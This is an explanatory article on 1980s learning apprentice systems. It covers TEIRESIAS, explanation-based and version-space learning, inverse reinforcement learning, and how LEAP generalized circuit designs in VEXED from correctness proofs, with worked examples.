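# Learning apprentice systems: programs that generalize from explained expert actions

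## What a learning apprentice is and why it was proposed

A learning apprentice is an interactive program that helps an expert with a task and learns new problem-solving rules from the steps the expert takes. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985) proposed the idea in *LEAP* because someone had to write down all the knowledge in the expert systems of the day, rule by rule. Their own apprentice, also called LEAP, helped with designing computer chips. Other researchers built apprentices for manufacturing and medicine, and parts of the idea were later used in tools for automating routine computer work and for building tutoring software.

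A learning apprentice starts with a domain theory, the facts and rules about its subject that its builders gave it. When the expert takes a step, the program uses this theory to explain why the step was a good one, then generalizes the explained step into a rule for later problems. The rule's usefulness depends a good deal on whether the explanation matches the expert's actual reason.

### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

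An expert system is a program that applies a large body of knowledge about one specialty to problems in that specialty, such as choosing an antibiotic. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave roughly this definition in *Expert Systems*, which compared the expectations of the time with the results of actual projects. They thought the flamboyant name "expert system" had helped to inflate those expectations.

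The design came out of a change of strategy in artificial intelligence. Davis (1979) recounts in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that early researchers looked for a single powerful problem-solving method for any domain, and later ones turned to large stores of specialized knowledge. MYCIN, the medical program Davis worked with, keeps its knowledge as if-then rules, separate from the general inference engine that applies them. According to one MYCIN rule, if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and its category is unknown, then there is weak evidence (0.3 on MYCIN's scale) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Replacing the medical rules with rules about another subject produces a different expert system that runs on the same engine.

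So the engine was reusable, but each new subject needed its own rules. Davis wrote that assembling a knowledge base by hand could take several person-years. The physician or chemist who had the knowledge often knew nothing about programming, so a programmer had to turn the expert's answers into code. Researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Tom Gruber, who worked on it as a doctoral student in the 1980s, came to regard it as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on his website, says relational databases prevailed instead because tables of facts are far easier to build and maintain.

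Davis's own remedy was TEIRESIAS, a program that took over part of the programmer's job. In his demonstration a physician runs MYCIN on a difficult case and disagrees with the result: *Pseudomonas* is on the list of likely organisms and should not be. TEIRESIAS traces the mistake back through the rules. The *Pseudomonas* rule fired because MYCIN had failed to assign the organism to a category. The physician confirms that all the existing rules are correct, so one must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prints a request for a rule that would place this organism among the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The physician types two conditions in English. TEIRESIAS misreads them as four, and the physician has to edit the result. (Davis had deleted a rule from MYCIN to stage all this, and he chose the example partly because it would show the misreading.)

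The strength of this method is that the physician only has to fill one gap, perhaps with a rule that nobody has ever put into words, rather than explain blood infections in general. But the physician still has to state the rule in general form, with the right conditions. Davis was clear that TEIRESIAS "does not attempt to derive new knowledge on its own". He contrasted it with programs that induced rules from a batch of data with hardly any human involvement. A learning apprentice falls between the two, since the human supplies a solved case and the program generalizes from it.

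### Learning from ordinary use

Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg defined learning apprentice systems as interactive consultants that "directly assimilate new knowledge by observing and analyzing the problem-solving steps" of their users during normal use. Normal use matters for the bottleneck because the training examples take little extra work to produce. A physician has to stop treating patients to teach TEIRESIAS, whereas a designer working with an apprentice is already designing a circuit and would have taken much the same steps anyway. The examples also come from problems that people in the field actually have.

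Most learning apprentices share a cycle. The program uses its existing rules to propose the next step in a problem, and the expert accepts the proposal or overrides it with a different step. An override suggests that the rules lack something, so the program looks for an explanation of the expert's step. In the strict case, this explanation is a derivation in the domain theory showing that the step achieves the goal. The program removes the details specific to this case and stores the rest as a rule. It can then use the new rule to propose steps in similar problems, and the expert can override those proposals too. Some apprentices make no proposals and only follow along while the expert works.

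An override is ambiguous, though, because the designer may have rejected the program's proposal as wrong or as correct but clumsy, and the recorded step looks the same either way. One way to find out is to ask. Gruber's thesis, published as a book in 1989, described a program that followed an expert through a task and then asked the expert to justify the decisions. In one experiment it interviewed a cardiac surgeon about treating a patient with signs of heart disease. Asking has its own drawback, because the program needed enough knowledge of diagnosis to give the surgeon a way to work on the case.

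### Explanation-based learning

A single example is compatible with many general rules, so a program that generalizes from one step needs a way to choose among them. In explanation-based learning, the program uses its domain theory to prove that the example works, then keeps only the features that the proof used.

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, illustrated the technique with a cup, an example they took over from Patrick Winston and colleagues. The program starts with a definition of a cup by its function, and with three rules that connect function to physical structure. In simplified notation:

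```
cup(x)          if  liftable(x) and stable(x) and open_vessel(x)
liftable(x)     if  light(x) and has_handle(x)
stable(x)       if  has_flat_bottom(x)
open_vessel(x)  if  has_upward_hollow(x)
```

The training example is one particular object. It is light, it has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow, it has a certain colour, and it belongs to Edgar. To prove that the object is a cup, the program shows that it is liftable (light, with a handle), stable (flat bottom) and an open vessel (upward hollow). The colour and the owner appear nowhere in the proof, so they drop out. With a variable in place of Edgar's cup, the result is a rule for recognizing cups by their shape and weight:

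```
cup(x)  if  light(x) and has_handle(x)
            and has_flat_bottom(x) and has_upward_hollow(x)
```

Besides the definition, the example and the domain theory, the method needs a fourth input, which Mitchell and colleagues called the operationality criterion. It specifies the terms the program must use to state the learned rule, here the structural features that a vision system could detect. Without it, the functional definition would already be a correct answer, and the program would have nothing to learn.

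In the cup example, generalizing amounts to swapping a name for a variable. That is not always enough, as a second example of theirs makes clear. A box with volume 1 and density 0.1 rests safely on an end table. In the domain theory, weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 unless there is information to the contrary, and stacking is safe if the upper object is the lighter one. Swapping names for variables would leave a rule about objects of volume 1 and density 0.1. Instead the program works backward from the conclusion through each rule in the proof, and computes at every stage which conditions are sufficient for that rule to apply. This procedure, goal regression, yields

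volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < 5 and end_table(*y*) → safe_to_stack(*x*, *y*)

A program that only compared examples would have had to try a vast number of simpler candidate conditions before reaching a product of two features.

The rule applies only to end tables, because the proof relied on their default weight. The proof guarantees only that the rule follows from the theory, so any error in the theory carries over to the rule. For example, if a particular table weighs 2 and the program has no record of this, the rule still allows a box that weighs 3 to be placed on it.

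It is also odd to call this learning, because the cup rule already followed logically from those four lines before anyone showed the program Edgar's cup. The example only determines which consequence the program works out. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this, and held that a program learns a definition for practical use by a particular agent on a particular task. The restriction to consequences of the theory matters a lot for an apprentice. If the expert's reason for a step lies outside the theory, no proof based on that reason exists, and the strict method has nothing to generalize.

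Winston's program, ANALOGY, had already loosened the requirement. It used a library of annotated cases instead of general rules about stability or lifting. The cases included a brick whose flat bottom makes it stable and a suitcase whose handle makes it liftable. By matching a cup against these, it could build a plausible explanation, though not a proof, and it generalized by assuming that each causal link in a stored case holds everywhere. Gerald DeJong's group at Illinois had different objections to the 1986 framework. In the journal's next issue, DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning* listed six problems with it. One area where they found it inadequate was learning from observation, which is close to what an apprentice does.

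### Induction and version spaces

The more common approach to generalization at the time was induction from many examples. An inductive program looks for features that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. It needs little knowledge of the subject, but its builders have to decide in advance which features and kinds of rule it may consider, and it cannot justify the rule it produces.

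Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, had worked out a way to learn rules from examples. The program represents the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far, called the version space, and removes the rules that each new example contradicts. It never has to backtrack, and it doesn't have to list every rule, since a most specific and a most general bound are often enough to define the set. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

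Suppose a rule for recognizing cups may either require or ignore each of the six features of Edgar's cup. After this first example, 2⁶ = 64 rules remain, from one that counts everything as a cup to one that requires all six features, including Edgar as the owner. A second cup, with a different colour and owner, cuts the set to 16. A vessel that matches the cups in shape but is too heavy to lift, and so is not a cup, leaves the 8 rules that require lightness. Three more non-cups, each missing a different one of the other structural features, leave a single rule. This takes six examples, whereas the explanation-based method reached the same rule from the first because its domain theory supplied the information that the other five provide here. The two methods also combine well. An explanation too weak to prove a rule can still shrink the set of candidates, and further examples can then narrow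 it down.

### The later meaning of "apprenticeship learning"

In machine learning today, "apprenticeship learning" usually refers to something else. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses the case where nobody has written down the reward but an expert can demonstrate the task. Its example is driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors.

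They assumed that the expert's reward for being in a state *s* is a weighted sum of known features, *R\**(*s*) = *w\** · *φ*(*s*), with unknown weights *w\**. Any way of behaving, or policy, *π* then has a vector of feature expectations *μ*(*π*), the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect over time, and the value of the policy is *w\** · *μ*(*π*). The algorithm alternates between two operations. It finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, and then it computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a margin above a small number *ε*. Some mixture *π̃* of the policies found along the way then has feature expectations within *ε* of the expert's, *μ_E*, and it follows that

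|*w\** · *μ*(*π̃*) − *w\** · *μ_E*| ≤ *ε*

The program performs almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover this function.

A learning apprentice produces an explicit rule from an explained step, and a person can read and dispute that rule. Abbeel and Ng's program instead produces a policy from recorded behaviour, without explaining any of the individual actions. Both depend on what their builders put in. If the list of features omits something the expert cares about, the performance guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's program weakens in proportion to the error. Similarly, a gap in the domain theory limits what an apprentice can explain.

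The terms were never used consistently. In the late 1980s, Wilkins's *Knowledge base refinement using apprenticeship learning techniques* applied the newer-sounding phrase "apprenticeship learning" to a learning apprentice of the older kind.

### LEAP, DISCIPLE and ODYSSEUS

LEAP, a system for chip design, proved that a circuit drawn by its user computed the required function, then turned the proof into a general rule for building such circuits. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987), in *DISCIPLE-1*, applied DISCIPLE to the manufacture of loudspeakers. DISCIPLE used explanations to narrow a version space of possible rules and to generate similar examples for the user to judge. When ODYSSEUS, Wilkins's system for medical diagnosis, could not explain a physician's action, it treated this as a sign that it lacked knowledge, and learned by finding what would complete the explanation.

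## How VEXED collected examples from ordinary circuit design

LEAP was designed to learn from people using VEXED, a digital circuit design program built by the same group at Rutgers University. VEXED is short for "VLSI expert editor", where VLSI (very-large-scale integration) means putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Design* (Mitchell, Steinberg and Shulman, 1985) described VEXED as an interactive consultant and reported on a prototype. VEXED worked as a design tool without any learning component, so designers had a reason to use it whether or not LEAP learned from them.

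### Designing a circuit one module at a time

The designer starts by typing in a functional specification, which describes the circuit's inputs and outputs and the function it has to compute, but not how to build it. Steinberg (1987), reporting on the group's experience with VEXED, used the example of one bit of a content-addressable memory, a memory that finds stored data by comparing it with a search pattern. The cell has to store a bit and signal whether an incoming bit matches it. VEXED's own notation resembles the programming language LISP. In plainer form, the main line of the specification is:

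```
out(i) is true  if and only if  match(i) = data_in(j),
where j is the latest time before i at which load was high
```

Another line fixes the electrical form of the output: 0 volts for true, and high impedance (in effect, a disconnected wire) for false.

At this point the screen shows one empty box for the whole cell, and the only pending task on the agenda is to refine that box. VEXED treats design as problem reduction, which means splitting a problem into simpler subproblems whose solutions combine into an answer. Refining a module therefore means breaking it into smaller connected modules, each with its own specification. When the designer selects the task, VEXED lists the matching implementation rules, each of which gives one correct way to build a module with a certain function.

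Eight rules match the memory cell. The designer in Steinberg's session picks one that applies whenever an output depends on an input from an earlier time. The rule splits the module into a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that computes the output from that value. VEXED draws the two new modules, writes their specifications and adds two tasks to the agenda. Further steps turn the memory into a loop of inverters and the comparison into a network of transistors.

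The designer decides which module to refine next and which rule to apply. VEXED keeps track of the unfinished modules, finds the matching rules and works out the consequences of each decision. If no rule matches, or none of the matching rules suits, the designer can draw the circuit for that module in a manual editor, so VEXED is usable with an incomplete set of rules. Steinberg thought that covering 90% of the steps in a range of designs probably takes far fewer rules than covering all of them.

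### How CRITTER carries constraints through a circuit

Designers often cannot know what the connections between modules should be until they explore how to build the modules, although ideally they would define the connections completely first and then design each module on its own. VEXED leaves the connections partly open, and each decision about one module can narrow the options for others. VEXED uses CRITTER to infer these effects, a process called constraint propagation. CRITTER is the subject of Van Kelly's doctoral thesis at Rutgers, *CRITTER system* (1985).

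CRITTER had earlier been part of REDESIGN, a program that helped engineers modify existing circuits. *An Intelligent Aid for Circuit Redesign* (Mitchell, Steinberg and colleagues, 1983), which describes REDESIGN, distinguishes a circuit's behaviour, what it actually does, from its specifications, what it must do to work correctly. For example, a module might add its inputs with a delay of 100 nanoseconds when the specification only requires a delay under 500. Both descriptions cover a signal's whole history, whereas many circuit simulators represent only its value at one moment.

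CRITTER works forward to derive a description of a module's outputs from a description of its inputs. It can also work backward from a requirement on the outputs to what must be true of the inputs to meet it, which is goal regression applied to signals. It can then check whether a signal's behaviour satisfies its specification.

For example, one circuit in a computer terminal converts character codes into dots on the screen, using a read-only memory chip that stores the font. The chip needs its address inputs to hold steady for at least 500 nanoseconds, but the incoming characters hold steady for only 300. Tracing the chip's requirement back to the incoming signal reveals this conflict, so the designer has to insert a latch, a component that captures each character and holds it for longer. The 500-nanosecond requirement comes from the choice of chip and is not in the terminal's specification.

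Standard simulators only work forward, from complete inputs. CRITTER also accepts partial descriptions, such as a signal's value without its timing, as Steinberg and Mitchell (1983) explained in *A Knowledge Based Approach to VLSI CAD*. This is useful in a half-finished design, where the designer has settled only some properties of most signals. Top-down design also makes the specifications stricter, because in VEXED the other modules may not exist yet, and each module has to work with any neighbours that meet their own specifications. An engineer changing one module in a finished circuit can assume that the others will keep behaving exactly as they do now.

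To propagate constraints, CRITTER replaces the symbol for a signal with the expression that describes it. The expressions become very large, so it then applies rewrite rules to simplify them. A full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, has about 20 modules when described at the level of transistors. Steinberg reported that on a Xerox workstation the propagation took five to ten minutes after each refinement, which was "barely tolerable", and that anything much larger would need a faster method. VEXED was propagating every constraint as far and as soon as possible, and the group was looking into limiting or delaying some of this work.

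### What an override records

When a designer draws a module by hand, LEAP gets a training example with three parts: the function the module must compute, what is known about its input signals, and the designer's circuit. The first two parts come from the specification and CRITTER's propagation.

If the designer of the memory cell ignores all eight rules and draws a circuit for the whole cell, the example consists of that circuit, the specification above, and whatever VEXED has recorded about the three inputs. The example includes information about the inputs because a circuit may be correct only for certain inputs. The terminal's font chip, for instance, works when a latch holds the characters steady but fails when the same characters come straight from the input.

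A VEXED designer works on one module at a time, so each hand-drawn circuit comes with the function it is meant to compute. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg saw this as an important advantage of learning from single steps. An apprentice given only finished circuits would have to work out what each decision contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. The schematic of the character circuit, for example, shows a latch, a memory chip and a shift register in a row, but it does not record that the latch is there because of the chip's timing. REDESIGN needed this kind of information, and its users had to supply it in a separate data structure called a design plan.

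Another reason learning from manual refinements was relatively easy, according to Steinberg, is that VEXED's rules describe correct constructions but not when to prefer them. LEAP therefore has to establish only that a circuit works, not that it was the best choice.

The examples also tend to arise where VEXED lacks knowledge. Drawing a circuit by hand takes more effort than picking a rule from a list, so designers have a reason to do it mostly when the list is empty or unsatisfactory. When a designer accepts a suggested rule, no example is produced, but LEAP would have had little to learn from it because VEXED already has the rule.

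VEXED could collect such examples only for functions that designers could specify. Steinberg found that its specification language was poorly suited to circuits whose output depends on an unlimited history of inputs. Without a specification, LEAP would have had nothing to prove about such a circuit, even if it was well designed.

### The grain-size problem

The scheme assumes that designers take steps of about the same size as VEXED's rules, but they may not. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg gave the example of a converter between serial data, whose bits arrive one after another on a single wire, and parallel data, whose bits arrive together on several wires. A designer who has built many of these may draw the whole converter in one step, where VEXED would use several refinements.

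They predicted two harms from this. First, LEAP would learn an uneven set of rules, with a single large rule for the converter alongside rules that introduce one or two components. The large rule would help only when someone needed the same kind of converter again. The intermediate steps might have been useful in many other circuits, but LEAP would not have learned them separately. Second, verification would be harder, because LEAP would have to prove all at once that a large circuit computes its function, without intermediate specifications to divide the proof into manageable pieces. Both were forecasts, since LEAP was still under development.

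Steinberg also listed steps designers take that do not fit VEXED's model of breaking a module into parts. One is inserting a converter between two modules because the first produces serial data and the next needs parallel. Another is rewriting a complicated logical expression in an equivalent form before building anything. A designer who does the rewriting mentally and draws only the result has combined two operations, and the recorded example omits the first. Steinberg expected that the group could add such operations to VEXED, as it had already added rules for merging neighbouring modules, but said this needed further work.

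### Students using VEXED

In 1987, VEXED had about 50 rules, which covered a few kinds of latch and most of the standard ways to build Boolean logic in NMOS, a type of chip technology. Students in the Rutgers chip-design class used this version for a homework assignment. About ten teams, mostly pairs, each designed one of three small circuits, one of which was a full adder. Around half the class came from electrical engineering and had no background in artificial intelligence. The students got no more documentation or help than for any other design tool in the course.

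The students managed to specify and design their circuits, except for a few who ran into bugs in the program. But some of the circuits were "wildly sub-optimal", with many more transistors than necessary. Correct rules can produce a circuit that works but is poorly designed, and the students often chose badly among the rules. Each rule came with a short English description of its effect and some advice on when to use it, but a major complaint was that these were hard to understand.

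Inexperience may explain part of this difficulty, but Steinberg suspected that it was inherent in the way VEXED worked. Steinberg, a better designer who knew the rules well, could get much better circuits out of the program, but only by thinking very hard. CRITTER shows how earlier decisions restrict the current one, but not how each current option would restrict later decisions. Computing this for every option might have taken too long. The designer needs an overall strategy, which VEXED does not represent.

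The homework was encouraging for LEAP because people with no training in artificial intelligence could write formal specifications and design one module at a time, and LEAP's examples depend on both. It did not test the learning itself. Steinberg described the first version of LEAP as "almost completed" then, and gave no figures for how often the students drew a module by hand, so it remained unknown how many usable examples ordinary design work would yield. The wasteful circuits are also a concern, because LEAP accepts any circuit it can prove correct. If a student overrides a good rule with a clumsy but working circuit, LEAP can learn the clumsy construction.

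### Pooling rules from many designers

A single designer fills gaps in the system's knowledge slowly. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg proposed distributing a learning apprentice to a large community of perhaps a thousand circuit designers and pooling the rules learned from all of them. This was only a proposal, made while LEAP was still being developed.

Steinberg estimated that a version of VEXED useful to professional designers would need fewer than 1,000 rules, compared with the 50 or so it had. A thousand designers could supply that many by contributing one rule each, but many of them would run into the same gaps and contribute near-duplicates, while rules for unusual circuits would arrive slowly.

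Pooling would also make it harder for designers to choose among rules. With only 50 rules, VEXED already offered eight ways to begin the memory cell. A larger rule base would produce longer lists, which would include every wasteful construction that another designer had drawn and LEAP had proved correct. Steinberg did not expect the added rules to slow the program's search much, because an index let VEXED find relevant rules without testing every one.

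## How LEAP turned one circuit into a general rule

When a designer draws a module by hand, LEAP has one function, one circuit and one set of input signals. It has to turn these into an implementation rule that also works for other functions and signals. LEAP generalizes both the IF side of the rule, which describes the function to build and the conditions its inputs must meet, and the THEN side, which describes the circuit.

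Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg illustrated this with a small module. It has four boolean inputs, meaning inputs that are either true or false, and its output must be

(I1 or I2) and (I3 or I4)

VEXED suggests the obvious circuit, an AND gate fed by two OR gates. The designer rejects this and draws three NOR gates instead. A NOR gate's output is true only when both its inputs are false. The first gate takes I1 and I2, the second takes I3 and I4, and the third takes the outputs of the other two. If I1 and I3 are true, the first two gates both give false, so the third correctly gives true. If I1 and I2 are both false, the first gate gives true, so the third correctly gives false.

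LEAP avoids overly broad rules by generalizing only as far as a proof of the circuit's correctness allows. The narrowest rule it could store is to use three NOR gates whenever a designer needs exactly this function, with signals that arrive at exactly these times. That rule is correct but almost useless. A broader rule, to replace every gate in VEXED's suggestion with a NOR gate, fits the example just as well but is wrong. Suppose the next designer needs (I1 and I2) or (I3 and I4), and VEXED suggests an OR gate fed by two AND gates. Three NOR gates in the same arrangement still compute the old function, so when only I1 and I3 are true, they output true where the designer needs false.

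### Which input signals the circuit can accept

The training example includes VEXED's information about the inputs, such as when each signal becomes valid and for how long. Most of this detail is irrelevant to whether the circuit works. To find the relevant details, LEAP starts from the operating conditions of the individual gates. In the published example, one condition is that a gate's two inputs must overlap for at least 3 nanoseconds. LEAP then propagates these conditions back through the circuit to its inputs, using the same kind of analysis as CRITTER.

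Suppose, to take some simple numbers, that the four inputs are valid during these periods, in nanoseconds:

| Input | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 0 | 40 |
| I2 | 5 | 45 |
| I3 | 10 | 50 |
| I4 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose also that every gate delays its output by 2 nanoseconds. I1 and I2 overlap from 5 to 40, so the first gate's output is valid from 7 to 42. I3 and I4 overlap from 10 to 30, so the second gate's output is valid from 12 to 32. Both inputs to the third gate are therefore valid from 12 to 32, which is 20 nanoseconds, and the gate needs only 3.

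This calculation shows that the circuit works for these particular signals. For a general condition, let input *k* be valid from time *s_k* to time *e_k*, and let each gate have delay *d*. The third gate requires

[min(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, *e*₄) + *d*] − [max(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄) + *d*] ≥ 3

The delays cancel, because every input passes through exactly one gate on its way to the third. What remains is

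min(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, *e*₄) − max(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄) ≥ 3

The inequality requires all four inputs to be valid together for at least 3 nanoseconds. The first two gates have their own conditions, but these are already met, because if all four signals overlap for 3 nanoseconds, any two of them do as well. One inequality has replaced eight exact times, and the rule now covers any boolean signals that satisfy it.

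The delays would not cancel in a lopsided circuit. If I1 and I2 passed through three gates before the last one while I3 and I4 passed through only one, the first pair would be delayed 4 nanoseconds more than the second. A short I3 signal could then end before the signals from I1 and I2 arrived, even if all four inputs had overlapped at the start. So the condition depends on the structure of the circuit, and LEAP has to compute it for each circuit a designer draws.

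This half of the process does not change the function, so the rule would still apply only to (I1 or I2) and (I3 or I4), though with a much wider choice of signals.

### Verification-based learning

LEAP generalizes the function and the circuit using a technique from *Verification-Based Learning* (Mahadevan, 1985). The technique is a form of explanation-based learning in which the explanation is a proof that a proposed solution meets its specification. While the cup program used a proof to learn how to recognize something, LEAP uses one to learn how to split a problem into subproblems, so the learned rule must also specify those subproblems.

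LEAP first composes the circuit's function from the functions of its parts. Each NOR gate computes the negation of an `or`, so the three gates together compute

```
not(or(not(or(I1, I2)), not(or(I3, I4))))
```

The specification, in the same notation, is

```
and(or(I1, I2), or(I3, I4))
```

The second step is to verify that these two expressions are equivalent. LEAP does this by rewriting the first into the second with known laws of logic. One of De Morgan's laws states that `not(or(p, q))` equals `and(not(p), not(q))`. Applied to the whole expression, it gives

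```
and(not(not(or(I1, I2))), not(not(or(I3, I4))))
```

A double negation has no effect, so LEAP can remove the pair on the left:

```
and(or(I1, I2), not(not(or(I3, I4))))
```

Removing the pair on the right leaves exactly the specification:

```
and(or(I1, I2), or(I3, I4))
```

The three rewriting steps show which features of the expressions make their outputs agree. None of the steps depends on `or(I1, I2)` being an `or`, or even on its involving two inputs. A truth table would have been enough to check correctness, since four inputs have only 16 combinations of values, but it would not have helped LEAP generalize because it doesn't show why the outputs agree.

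The third step extracts this information by propagating conditions backward through the proof. Starting from the last rewriting law, LEAP determines what form an expression must have for each law to apply. The result is as follows, where *a* and *b* stand for any boolean functions.

| Point in the proof | Expression in the example | General form |
|---|---|---|
| After the second removal | `and(or(I1, I2), or(I3, I4))` | `and(a, b)` |
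| Before the second removal | `and(or(I1, I2), not(not(or(I3, I4))))` | `and(a, not(not(b)))` |
| Before the first removal | `and(not(not(or(I1, I2))), not(not(or(I3, I4))))` | `and(not(not(a)), not(not(b)))` |
| Before De Morgan's law | `not(or(not(or(I1, I2)), not(or(I3, I4))))` | `not(or(not(a), not(b)))` |

The bottom row describes the general class of circuits that this proof can verify. The outer `not(or(...))` is required because the proof applies De Morgan's law to it. Each of its two arguments must begin with a `not` so that there is a double negation to remove later.

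Fourth, LEAP generalizes the original specification to match. Applying the same three rewriting steps to `not(or(not(a), not(b)))` gives `and(a, b)`. The specification thus changes from a conjunction of two disjunctions, as in the example, to a conjunction of any two boolean functions.

The last step is to write the rule:

```
IF    the function to build is  and(a, b),
      where a and b are any boolean functions
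THEN  build one module that computes  not(a),
      build another module that computes  not(b),
      and connect their outputs to a NOR gate
```

The rule keeps only the last of the designer's three NOR gates. The designer used the other two to compute `not(or(I1, I2))` and `not(or(I3, I4))`, which the rule treats as new subproblems. When VEXED applies the rule to the original function, it still has to refine two modules, and it reproduces the designer's circuit if it has a rule for building a negated `or` with a NOR gate.

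The timing condition has to change along with the circuit. The two new modules have not been designed yet, so their delays are unknown and the rule cannot set a definite timing requirement for I1 to I4. Instead, the 3-nanosecond overlap has to apply to the two signals that enter the NOR gate, which are the outputs of the new modules. Once a designer has decided how to build the modules, constraint propagation can carry this requirement back through them.

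A later designer might need a module that computes `and(xor(c, d), e)`, where `xor` is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The rule applies, with `xor(c, d)` as *a* and `e` as *b*, even though this function has little in common with the training example apart from the outer `and`. The resulting design uses one module that is true when `c` and `d` are equal, an inverter for `e`, and a NOR gate to combine them.

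The rule also applies to a plain `and(c, d)`, where it produces two inverters and a NOR gate. That circuit is correct, but in NMOS it takes more transistors than an ordinary AND gate, so LEAP needs separate control rules for determining when the construction is worth using.

### Choosing among the branches of the backward pass

The table of general forms leaves out a complication. The law for removing a double negation can apply anywhere inside an expression, so it requires only that the expression contain `not(not(...))` somewhere. Such a condition can usually be satisfied in several ways, so propagating it backward produces a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or".

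Take the point just after De Morgan's law, where the expression has the form `and(not(p), not(q))`. It contains a double negation if any of these is true:

- *p* begins with `not`, so that `not(p)` is itself a double negation
- *q* begins with `not`
- *p* already has a double negation somewhere inside it
- *q* already has a double negation somewhere inside it

The proof removes two double negations, and the alternatives to each removal combine with those of the other. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the proof. Most combinations describe circuits that no one has drawn and that may be of no interest.

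LEAP uses the example to prune the list. The proof it has just completed bound each variable in each law to a particular expression. In De Morgan's law, *p* was bound to `not(or(I1, I2))`, which begins with `not`, and the first removal took place there. LEAP therefore keeps the first alternative for that removal and discards the other three. The second removal took place on the right, where *q* was `not(or(I3, I4))`, so LEAP keeps the second alternative for that removal. This leaves a single pattern, `not(or(not(a), not(b)))`.

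Any circuit that fits the pruned pattern is correct, but the same laws could also verify some circuits that don't fit it, such as one with a redundant pair of inverters inside *p*. LEAP leaves out these circuits to keep the rule short and the computation manageable, and it can still learn about them separately if a designer draws one.

### How the proof limits the rule

A correct circuit can have more than one proof, and different proofs can support different rules. LEAP could also have verified the three NOR gates by expanding both expressions until each was a list of pairs:

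(I1 and I3) or (I1 and I4) or (I2 and I3) or (I2 and I4)

This proof is as valid as the one with De Morgan's law, but to get the four pairs it must use the fact that each half of the specification is an `or` of two terms. Propagating conditions back through it would give a rule for conjunctions of two disjunctions, which would not apply to `and(xor(c, d), e)` as it stands. The shorter De Morgan proof leads to the broader rule because it takes apart less of the specification. How much LEAP learns from a circuit therefore depends partly on which laws are in its domain theory and the order in which it tries them.

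A theory without the law for double negation might be unable to show that the three NOR gates meet their specification. The circuit would still work, but LEAP would learn no rule from it. Hall noted this limitation in explanation-based approaches generally, including Mahadevan's.

### Integrals and shift registers

Mahadevan presented verification-based learning as a general strategy for problem reduction and also tried it on symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula for an integral. Integration suits the method because people often solve an integral by reducing it to simpler ones, and because checking an answer, which only requires differentiating it, is much easier than finding one.

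A simple reduction shows how the steps carry over. Suppose a student replaces

∫(*x*² + cos *x*) d*x*  with  ∫*x*² d*x* + ∫cos *x* d*x*

To verify this, a program differentiates the right-hand side. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and differentiating an integral gives back the function inside it. Applying the second law to each integral produces *x*² + cos *x*, the function the student had to integrate. As in the circuit proof, where De Morgan's law distributed `not`, one law distributes an operation over two parts, and then two cancellations restore the original parts. No step depends on what *x*² and cos *x* are, so the generalized rule is that the integral of any sum *f* + *g* splits into the integrals of *f* and *g*, provided both exist.

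At the same 1985 conference, *Generalizing Logic Circuit Designs by Analyzing Proofs of Correctness* (Ellman, 1985) presented another program that generalized a circuit design from a proof of its correctness. The program started from a circular shift register, which moves every bit in a row one place along and returns the bit at the end to the beginning. This shift is one way of rearranging the bits, and the program generalized the design into a schema for devices that perform any rearrangement. This design would have been hard to generalize by inspecting its wiring, because the generalization has to drop the example's most conspicuous feature, the regular one-place shift.

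In *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins reviewed the conference's 31 machine learning papers and listed learning apprentices and explanation-based methods among the areas that received the most attention.

### The 1993 experiment

A worked example shows that the method can produce a good rule from a circuit chosen to illustrate it, but not how many of the rules a design program needs could be learned this way. *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1993) addressed this question with an experimental study of LEAP. By then the system combined verification-based learning, which supplied correct ways to decompose a module, with a second technique for learning which decomposition to prefer.

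Researchers compared what LEAP learned with a hand-built knowledge base for boolean circuit design, and found that it had learned "a significant subset" of it. The study also revealed some limitations of LEAP, which suggested several directions for research on more effective apprentices.

The comparison with hand-written rules does not measure whether designers with the learned rules produce better circuits or finish sooner. Boolean design also suits a program that learns from proofs. A short list of laws is enough, in principle, to prove any two equivalent boolean expressions equal, so a correct circuit always has an explanation for the program to find. Circuits that store information are harder because a proof about them has to account for earlier signal values.

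## Why a step works and why the expert chose it

LEAP can prove that the designer's three NOR gates compute the required function, but it could prove the same about VEXED's suggestion, the AND gate fed by two OR gates. A correctness proof therefore doesn't explain why the designer preferred one correct step over another.

### Three motives for one circuit

In NMOS, the chip technology that VEXED's rules covered, an inverter takes two transistors, and a two-input NOR or NAND gate (NAND is AND with its output inverted) takes three. OR and AND gates need an extra inverter, so each takes five transistors and two stages instead of one. VEXED's suggestion therefore uses 15 transistors and passes a signal through four stages, while the designer's circuit uses 9 transistors and two stages.

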